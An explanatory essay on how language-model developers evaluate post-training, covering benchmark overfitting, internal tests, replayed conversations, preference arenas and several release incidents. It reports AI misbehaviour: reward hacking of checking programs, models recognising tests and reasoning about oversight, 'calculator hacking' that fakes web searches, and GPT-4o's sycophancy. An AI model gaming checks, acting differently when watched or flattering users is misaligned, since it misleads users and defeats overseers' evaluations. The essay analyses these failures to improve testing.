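The persona data looked like the best choice during development, but almost none of its benefit carried over. The team made the data by having a language model write tasks from the viewpoint of many imaginary people. It included nearly 30,000 instruction-following examples, which covered exactly the 25 constraint types in IFEval. With the persona data, the IFEval score was 19.2 points higher, but the IFEval-OOD score was 0.4 points lower.

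A training dataset that raises scores on an old test but not on a new one is much stronger evidence of overfitting than a low score on the new test. The final 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 83.2% on IFEval and 27.8% on IFEval-OOD, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 88.0% and 34.5%. Lambert and colleagues infer that models generally overfit to IFEval. They may be right, but some of the constraints in IFEval-OOD are obviously difficult, and a harder test lowers every model's score. Difficulty can't so easily explain why a dataset that adds 19 points on one test adds nothing on the other. Teams should therefore compare *gains* on the two sides of the suite and be wary of reading much into the gap between scores.

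The later training stages, DPO and RL, were more successful. They raised the smaller model's IFEval-OOD score from 17.6% to 24.3%, so the model did learn something general about following constraints. But a model trained against a checking program can also learn to satisfy the program without answering the prompt. In one RL experiment, a model asked to give the length of a pen in five paragraphs replied "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on, and never mentioned a pen.

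The held-out suite had no safety test, which is a serious gap. The team checked safety only on development benchmarks, so the experiment can't show whether those results would carry over to new kinds of harmful requests.

### Constraints outside IFEval

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, a separate public test of unfamiliar constraints. The paper found that most models overfit to a small set of constraint types, and that IFBench remained difficult even after training that targeted instruction following. According to *LIFT* (2026), which presents a competing benchmark, IFBench has 300 prompts, and its creators also published a training set that uses the programs that check responses as rewards.

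Olmo 3's IFBench score rose by about 20 points when the Allen Institute extended RL. An equal gain on IFEval would be less informative because IFEval's constraint types are so common in training data. But the IFBench gain is evidence of a general skill only to the extent that the training data leaves out the constraints IFBench tests.

Like IFEval, IFBench uses only constraints that a program can check, and some of its instructions seem contrived. The constraints apply to the whole answer, whereas a real user might want only the second paragraph in a formal style. A model could therefore generalise well from IFEval to IFBench and still be poor at following ordinary instructions.

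### Why held-out benchmarks wear out

A held-out score is trustworthy because nothing the team did depended on it, and it becomes less trustworthy once the team uses it to make a decision. Suppose two recipes do equally well on the development benchmarks and the team picks the one with the higher held-out score. Part of that recipe's lead may be specific to the questions in the held-out set. The team has now selected for that part, so the next held-out score will be slightly too high.

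One such choice does little harm, but the harm adds up over many. Ten yes-or-no decisions can lead to any of $2^{10}=1{,}024$ recipes. If a team uses held-out scores to make all ten, it has in effect searched those recipes for one that suits the held-out questions, even though it trained only a few models and never trained on the questions themselves. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overestimates the chosen recipe, even when all the recipes are equally good.

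A benchmark also stops being an independent test once developers learn from a failure on it. The Tülu 3 team learned from its DeepMind Mathematics result that its models relied too much on LaTeX. Fixing that in the next model would be sensible, but a better score on DeepMind Mathematics would then show only that the fix had worked. The team would need a different test to find out whether the new model had some other narrow habit.

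One team may also develop its model on a benchmark that another team holds out. Lambert and colleagues held out GPQA when developing Tülu 3 in 2024, and a year later Hugging Face used GPQA's Diamond subset as the main knowledge test while developing SmolLM3. A team that starts from someone else's model can't be sure that a public benchmark is held out, because the model's developer may have tuned for it. Lambert and colleagues make this point about their own comparisons, since they didn't tune Tülu 3 for the held-out tests but other developers may have tuned the rival models for them.

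A team can slow overfitting to its held-out suite by deciding in advance when to check the results and recording each check. It can also have one person run the suite and report only whether any skill has fallen by more than an agreed amount, so that the rest of the team learns much less about the test than it would from a full table of scores. When a held-out result changes the training recipe, the team should move that benchmark to the development side and find a replacement before the next model.

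## Why do developers build internal evaluations?

A team can write its own tests when repeated use has made its held-out benchmarks less reliable. If it never publishes them, other people can't copy the questions into training data. Newly written public benchmarks such as GDPval have some of this protection at first, but lose it as copies spread. Even a private test becomes less reliable if the team keeps using its scores to choose training recipes.

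Developers often write their own tests because no public one covers the behaviour they want. Hugging Face believes public benchmarks can't replace tests aimed at the particular capabilities a developer needs. Sometimes a developer discovers the need for a test only after release. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from the way users respond. Any failure found this way can become a test for the next model.

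An internal test can also measure one behaviour much more precisely than a general benchmark. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 prompts in a public benchmark depend on a certain behaviour, and a new checkpoint goes from failing all ten to passing all ten. The total score rises by one percentage point, which is easy to miss. On a test that contains only such prompts, the score rises from 0 to 100%. The team can also design the test around a particular comparison. For example, OpenAI translated an internal test of expert tasks in science, law, engineering and other fields, then compared pass rates to find out whether its ChatGPT agent does worse in some languages than in others.

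### A test for switching reasoning on and off

SmolLM3 is a *hybrid reasoning model*, meaning that users can choose between long-reasoning and concise modes. Alibaba's Qwen3 models offer the same choice. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares each mode separately with other models. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B beat an earlier Qwen reasoning model on 17 of 23 benchmarks. Results like these don't show whether the model obeys a user who changes the mode partway through a conversation.

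The Qwen team built an internal evaluation called ThinkFollow to measure this. It inserts tags into a conversation at random, some telling the model to reason and others telling it not to, and checks whether the model switches each time. Hugging Face made its own version for SmolLM3 in five steps:

1. The engineers started from a gap they had observed. In an earlier project, Open-R1, a base model trained only on single-turn reasoning examples had failed to reason properly in conversations with several turns.
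2. They chose a criterion that a program can check. SmolLM3 writes its reasoning in a marked block before the answer and leaves the block empty when it answers directly. The engineers took prompts from Multi-IF, a benchmark of instructions given over several turns, and checked whether the block in each reply was empty.
3. They measured a baseline. Their first hybrid version of SmolLM3 failed badly at turning reasoning on after the first turn.
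4. They changed the training data by adding a new dataset, IFThink. To make it, they took single-turn prompts from Tülu 3's instruction-following data and had Qwen3-32B write further instructions for a second and third turn, along with reasoning for the replies.
5. They retrained the model with IFThink in the mixture and repeated the test. The model did dramatically better and now behaved consistently across turns.

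The original data mixture helps explain the failure. About 93% of its roughly 30,000 examples with reasoning came from two datasets whose conversations averaged two messages, a question and an answer. About half of the examples without reasoning came from a dataset whose conversations averaged more than six messages. The model had therefore seen many later turns without reasoning and few with it. The test showed that the trouble began after the first turn, so the engineers knew to add multi-turn conversations with reasoning.

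An average over all replies could have hidden much of the problem. Suppose each conversation has three turns, and half the tags at every turn call for reasoning. A model that obeys the first tag and never reasons afterwards gets all the first turns right and half of the later ones, so it scores 67% overall. If the team separates the results by turn and requested mode, it sees 0% on later turns where the user wanted reasoning.

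The software around the model can also invalidate the check. When a developer turns off Qwen3's reasoning through a setting, the software writes the empty block at the start of the reply and the model continues from there (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). A tester who used that setting would find an empty block every time, regardless of what the model had learned, so the check only works if the model writes the block itself.

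Even then, a model that leaves the reasoning block empty may still reason at length in its answer, as SmolLM3's concise mode did after RL. A block with text in it may contain only one useless sentence. Counting the tokens in the block and in the answer would help catch both problems. This test also could not reveal that a bug had deleted every system message from the training data, which the engineers discovered by chatting with the model.

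### Success on a developer's own work

Some developers also measure how often their models succeed at jobs that employees give them. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report subtitled "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how many research tasks the company's coding agents completed without human help:

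| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's researchers actually delegated these tasks, so nobody had to invent them. An earlier report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), describes how the company judged them. An AI agent classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, using only tasks whose actual outcome it could determine. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and grouped the rest by an estimate of how long they would take a person. Its graph of success over time also omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

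OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison. Counting only unaided successes would exclude more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data, because those tasks needed at least one human intervention.

Leaving out uncertain cases could bias such a measure considerably. If the classifier can settle 60 of 100 tasks and finds that 46% of those succeeded, or about 28 tasks, the true success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 28%, if every unsettled task failed, to 68%, if every one succeeded. The 46% figure is right only if the unsettled tasks succeed about as often as the others, which is doubtful when vague tasks are both harder to do and harder to judge.

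Researchers may also have changed what they delegate, as OpenAI itself warns. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of it, the overall success rate would rise from about 36% to 57% even if the agents got no better at either.

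A team can separate the two effects if it records the type of each task. Let $w_j$ be the share of tasks of type $j$ and $s_j$ the success rate on them, with a prime for the later period. The change in the overall rate $S$ is

$$S'-S=\sum_j w_j(s'_j-s_j)+\sum_j(w'_j-w_j)s'_j.$$

The first sum is the gain the team would have seen with the old mix of work, and the second comes from delegating different work. In the example, the first sum is zero. The first sum can still mislead if researchers learn to pick easier tasks within a type.

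These measures are a poor way to choose between neighbouring checkpoints, because the harness and the researchers' habits change over the same months as the model. They are more useful for deciding what to improve next. A gap as large as 79% versus 25% is a good reason to collect training examples of serving code, and to turn some past tasks into a fixed test that the team can repeat on every candidate.

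Employees' opinions are a useful check on success rates. OpenAI's researchers still complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A success rate doesn't show whether the completed tasks were worth doing.

Two developers' measures may also sound alike but not be comparable. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that people chose to delegate, so we can't tell from these figures which company is ahead.

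### Replaying real conversations

Conversations with users are another source of ready-made tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method they tried on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. Grading models check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and a separate automated audit looks for new kinds. After a release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic to see how accurate their forecasts were.

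Replayed conversations look much less like tests than ordinary benchmarks do. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. To measure it, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was real use or an evaluation. They also counted how often the model had reasoned about the oversight process while working, which they call *metagaming*:

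| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| AIME | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 29.1% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private) | 98.9% | 0.8% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.0% |

Keeping a test private evidently doesn't prevent a model from recognizing it as a test. GPT-5.2 identified tests mostly by obvious features of their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

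The first column shows what the model could recognise when asked, which isn't the same as what it was thinking during the task. On the capability tests, it never explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment evaluation, so such awareness probably didn't distort the mathematics scores. Distortion is a greater concern for tests of honesty or rule-following. In one group of tests for scheming, the model's reasoning showed this awareness in 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real traffic.

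Replay also gives a team more chances to see rare failures. If a failure occurs in a share $r$ of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ random conversations is $1-(1-r)^n$. For a failure that affects three conversations in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 gives only a 3% chance, while a sample of 100,000 gives 95%. OpenAI presents this as replay's advantage, since a team can improve coverage by spending more on computing instead of writing more tests by hand. Hand-written tests are still better for very rare and severe failures, because developers can set up the dangerous situation directly.

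The forecasts were useful but not precise. For misbehaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. But when the researchers used replay to predict exact rates for GPT-5.4 in 20 categories, only 11 of its predictions were closer than an assumption of no change, and it was no more accurate on average. This was partly because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories. In the 11 categories with a real change to detect, replay was more accurate than that assumption in 8.

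The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later tried the automated audit on that model, they found that it would have revealed the behaviour before release.

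They traced errors like this by having GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic. Because the model and conversations were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come mostly from the test environment, which turned out to be the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A post-training team could run the same control with its current model, and fix the environment if the rates don't match, before using replay to compare checkpoints.

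Agents are harder to replay because the files their tools read or edit may have changed since the original session. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. A third model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time at first. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

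A sample of real traffic represents only the conversations a team can use. The main study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, programming traffic and conversations with attached files. Such a sample would miss much of what matters to a team building a model for office work.

### When a test shares parts with training

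Keeping a test private protects it from other people's training data, but not from the developer's own. Hugging Face built IFThink with a method based on Multi-IF and then retested SmolLM3 on Multi-IF prompts. The improvement is good evidence that the model learned to switch modes in conversations of that kind, but weaker evidence that it can do so in ordinary conversations, which may run to ten turns and contain no formal instructions. The skill may not carry over, just as the persona data for Tülu 3 helped on IFEval but not on unfamiliar constraints. Testing SmolLM3 on longer conversations from a different source would have been a better check.

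Sharing code between training and evaluation can be worse, because the model may learn to exploit a fault that the test can't detect. For example, a checker might count a reasoning block as non-empty if it contains a single line break. If a team uses that checker both to reward the model in RL and to test it afterwards, the model can learn to write just the line break and get a perfect score. A second checker, preferably written by someone who hasn't seen the first, would probably expose the problem, as would reading a few dozen replies.

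Replayed traffic carries a similar risk, because the conversations a developer may replay often come from the same users as those it may train on. It therefore makes sense to set the test conversations aside before building a training set, and to divide the data by user, since one person may make nearly the same request many times. Related models may also overlook the same faults, which matters when one grades another, as when Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade later models in the same series. The researchers had validated the graders beforehand, but they acknowledge that detecting deception often depends on the tested model revealing its intentions in its reasoning.

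### What outsiders can check

Outside readers usually can't repeat an internal evaluation and may not know when it has changed. OpenAI disclosed that it had made the grader for its translated test stricter between two successive products, deep research and ChatGPT agent. The disclosure matters because a stricter grader can make a better model look worse. Readers have only the published scores and can't rerun the old model with the new grader, as a developer can.

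The developer also chooses how to describe its results. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The commentator Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public wording left out most of that uncertainty. METR, an outside reviewer with access to the private version, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed a related threshold, Anthropic's early warning threshold.

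Outside review helps, but the public may still not see the evidence. METR also examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR describes as open to several interpretations.

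Developers can make their private results more credible by committing to predictions in advance. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, and they published the comparison in which replay failed to beat the assumption of no change. They updated the method after the model's release, so the forecasts weren't made entirely beforehand, but committing to them left much less room to choose a flattering result.

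Public conversations can partly replace private ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) propose using them to let outsiders test models under realistic conditions. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent traffic. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to catch a large discrepancy in a developer's claims but not a small one. Developers can also train on WildChat, as Lambert and colleagues did for Tülu 3, so outsiders would do well to collect newer conversations too.

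## What can informal testing and preference votes show?

An early hybrid version of SmolLM3 had acceptable benchmark scores, but it ignored everything Hugging Face's engineers put in the *system message*, including an instruction to act like a pirate. The system message is the text at the start of a conversation in which a developer tells the model how to behave.

The cause was a bug in the code that prepared the training data, which emptied the custom instructions field in every example. In one example, the assistant answers a question about an iPhone as a vampire, but the default message about a helpful assistant named SmolLM had replaced the instruction to be a "vampire technologist". Examples like this teach a model that characters appear for no reason, and SmolLM3 did tend to switch character in the middle of a conversation. SystemChats, the dataset that defined its characters in the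 custom instructions field, supplied about 64% of the examples.

Fixing the bug left the benchmark scores unchanged, probably because the benchmarks didn't test personas set in a system message. IFEval, for example, puts its constraints in the user's request. But a person needed only a few prompts to tell the broken model from the repaired one, because the bug affected nearly every conversation with a persona.

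An earlier model, SmolLM, answered "How are you?" with equations after the team fine-tuned it on WebInstruct, a dataset that had seemed excellent but was weighted heavily towards science. The engineers noticed the problem while chatting with the model and made a small dataset of everyday conversations to correct it.

Hugging Face advises teams to try their models by hand even when the scores look fine, and says this will usually reveal subtle bugs in the training data. This is a rule of thumb from experienced engineers, who don't report how many checkpoints they tested this way without finding a problem.

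### When good scores outweighed testers' doubts

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

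The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new RL reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release:

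| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| *A/B test*, in which a small share of users got the new model | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| A test for sycophancy | The release process had none |

The expert testers hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their vague unease and encouraging numbers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, which it now calls the wrong decision. The blogger Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting automated tests and the A/B test over its testers.

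A good reason to agree with Willison is that the A/B test was not an independent check. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the same kind of rating had been used as a reward in training. A model trained to earn approval will probably earn it in a test as well. The testers instead judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave.

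But "slightly off" is easy to take seriously in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt the same about updates that turned out well. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates, holding back every one of those would block many good ones. A team can measure how often its testers' unease is justified by recording each tester's verdict before release and comparing it with what happens afterwards.

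In response, OpenAI committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

### When users noticed before the developer did

Users can find faults that staff miss. In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the model. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs. Another occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The third could make the software discard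 the most probable next token.

Anthropic admits that its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting. The routing bug shows how this can happen. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. Suppose it lowered the success rate on those requests from 80% to 60%. The overall rate would fall by 0.16 points, far too little to notice. A tester who sent 50 independent requests would have only a 33% chance of reaching a wrong server. But a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, and could see the full 20-point drop for a whole session.

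A routine change on 29 August made the bug much worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic says it was also slow to respond because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which hides them from tests that grade only the result, and because privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

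Complaints about Claude Code rose again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes to the product:

| Change | In effect (2026) | What users experienced | What internal checks had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | A less intelligent agent | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
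| Deleting old reasoning when a user resumed an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | A forgetful, repetitive agent, because a bug repeated the deletion at every turn | No fault in code reviews, automated tests or staff use |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse coding | No decline at first, then a 3% drop on one test in a broader suite |

Both the formal tests and employees' informal testing missed the deletion bug. Many employees were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. The bug also appeared only after a session had sat idle for an hour, which few testers would think to try.

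The change in reasoning effort failed for a different reason. Anthropic correctly predicted from its tests that results would be slightly worse, but misjudged how much users would mind. A team can't tell from an accuracy score whether a faster answer is worth a small loss of quality, so it has to ask the people who will use the model.

Complaints are also hard to interpret. Some users are always unhappy, and Anthropic says it couldn't at first distinguish the reports from normal variation. The delay was costly, and Fortune (2026) reports that customers said they had cancelled subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's response. A complaint also doesn't show which part of the system is at fault. In both episodes users blamed Claude, but the faults were in the serving software or the product around the model.

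### How an arena turns votes into ratings

Developers can turn people's impressions into a number by collecting votes. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, does this in public. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or for a tie. Visitors can also choose two models by name to compare, but Arena doesn't count those votes in its rankings.

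Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. The arena instead gives each model $i$ a rating $R_i$ such that its chance of beating model $j$ is

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}.$$

For a 100-point lead, the exponent is $-0.25$, and $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.56, so the stronger model should win $1/1.56$, or 64%, of the votes. A 10-point lead corresponds to only 51.4%, so neighbouring models on a leaderboard can be almost impossible to tell apart in use.

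The operators fit a *Bradley–Terry model*, which means finding the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, with a tie counted as half a win for each side. Only differences between ratings affect the probabilities, so the operators have to fix the scale by choosing one language model's rating. For years they set Mixtral, an older open model, at 1,114.

The method can compare two models even if voters have never seen them side by side. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, it predicts that A will win 76% of votes against C. This assumes that a single number can describe each model's appeal, which isn't quite true if programmers prefer one model and people who want poems prefer another.

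The top of a ranking can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes that most affected the ranking. Removing two of 57,477 votes put a different version of GPT-4 in first place. In both votes, that version had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

This result is less alarming than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes. Removing two at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. When they applied the same method to professional basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed which team came first. Such a result mainly shows that the two leaders were practically tied. The ranking from MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was much sturdier, and changing its leader required removing 92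 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the experts and the questions, but MT-bench also compares only six models, which may have differed more in performance.

### What wins votes

More votes make a rating more precise, but they don't change what voters like. Hugging Face warns that crowds tend to reward sycophancy and flowery language over usefulness, and treats their votes as a weak signal.

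LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the arena, measured part of this effect in August 2024 by adding four features to the rating model: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and list items. This is similar to the length correction for AlpacaEval. With style held constant, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models, so some of their popularity had evidently come from presentation. Arena reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

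Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emojis and positive tone. They caution that the analysis is observational. If better answers are also more cheerful, correcting for cheerfulness removes some real quality from the rating. The corrected and uncorrected ratings are more informative together than either is alone, because a checkpoint that gains only in the uncorrected rating has probably changed its style.

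### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, a family of open models. An "experimental" version of one of them, Maverick, ranked second in the arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users of the public version soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version that had won the votes.

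LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the experimental model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to optimise for human preference. Neowin reports that when LMArena tested the public version, the model ranked below rivals that were already months old. A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its scores.

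Meta had partly disclosed the difference by labelling the model experimental, but few leaderboard readers would have guessed that the label meant a different style of answer. The two versions of Maverick also show how far training for votes can raise a ranking, although nobody outside Meta can say how much of the difference in ranking was due to style without details of the training.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

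Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a larger criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They examined records of about two million arena contests involving 243 models and found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased versions and published only the score of the one they chose to release. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, just as it does when a team chooses among recipes. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 11 points (a margin of error of about ±21), the highest score among 10 identical models will be about 17 points too high on average, and the highest among 27 will be about 22 points too high.

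Singh and colleagues tried this on the real arena by submitting the same checkpoint of their Aya Vision 8B model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the two scores for the identical checkpoints have overlapping margins of error. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from that kind of error.

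LMArena has a stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points from 10 versions in another, and LMArena points out that these figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. LMArena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes arrive after release.

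Fresh votes correct only for luck, however. If a developer tries 27 styles and finds one that voters really prefer, the advantage remains. LMArena regards helping developers find their best models as part of the arena's purpose. That defence works only if the model voters like best is also the most useful one, and Llama 4 and GPT-4o both give reason to doubt this. Willison was disappointed that the operators' first reply did not address developers choosing their best score. He adds that the unpublished scores would help people judge how well each company is doing.

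The dispute also concerned training data. A developer whose models appear in more contests sees more of the prompts that visitors write, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. To test whether training on this data helps, they fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing increasing shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that a gain on Arena-Hard isn't a gain in the arena itself, where people judge the responses. The objection is fair, but overfitting would also produce a large gain on arena-like prompts and little elsewhere.

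Both sides had interests at stake. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the arena, and LMArena was defending its reputation. LMArena pointed out that in March 2024 it had published rules for testing unreleased models. Those rules, from LMSYS, describe anonymous tests with results shared privately. But after the criticism, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions.

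The operators later changed how they present the scores. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* introduced a "provisional" mark for models whose developers had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. The mark would remain until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. Under the April 2026 version, Arena marks a score as preliminary if it is based on votes from before the model's release, until the model has enough new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time and publication of every score. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test multiple versions and receive the results privately.

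### Making informal tests more reliable

People will keep testing models informally because they learn things from it that benchmarks don't show. Lambert says that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in the same week of February 2026, had nearly equal benchmark scores, and people discovered the differences by using them. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical users and found that 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its scores suggested. The users volunteered through social media, so they were probably more interested in testing models than most people.

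Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums and videos. They found that testers personalise both the prompts they write and the standards they use to judge answers. To study the effect of both, they took programming problems from an existing benchmark and had a language model rewrite them as four imaginary users might put them. Model judges then compared answers from each user's point of view. The judges chose an answer that solved the problem over one that didn't, and chose by style when both answers solved it or both failed.

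The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model from OpenAI:

| Imaginary user | Original prompts | Prompts rewritten for the user | Prompts with neutral rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 77% | 6% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 55% | 2% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 43% | 10% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 58% | 93% |

GPT-5.1 tends to give a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explains like a tutor. The original prompts didn't indicate that the user was a beginner, and the judge preferred GPT-OSS-20B's answers. When the prompts made this clear, GPT-5.1 adapted and usually won. A tester who wants to know how beginners will find a model should therefore write prompts as a beginner would, instead of pasting in a benchmark question and imagining a beginner's reaction. The exact percentages should be treated with caution because, although six human annotators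 mostly agreed with the model judges on the original prompts, the check on the rewritten prompts was too small to be conclusive.

A fixed list of prompts prevents testers from giving one checkpoint easier questions than another. The failures in this section suggest including a greeting, a persona in the system message, a long conversation that resumes after a break, and a user who is confidently wrong and wants agreement. But a fixed list can only reveal faults that somebody has thought of, so testers also need time to use the model freely, with the build and settings that users will get.

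Hiding the checkpoints' names and shuffling the order of the answers keeps testers from favouring the version they worked on. Blind comparison doesn't protect against flattery, which testers may prefer in a single answer but find tiresome after a week. OpenAI concluded that it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, so some comparisons should last several turns or days.

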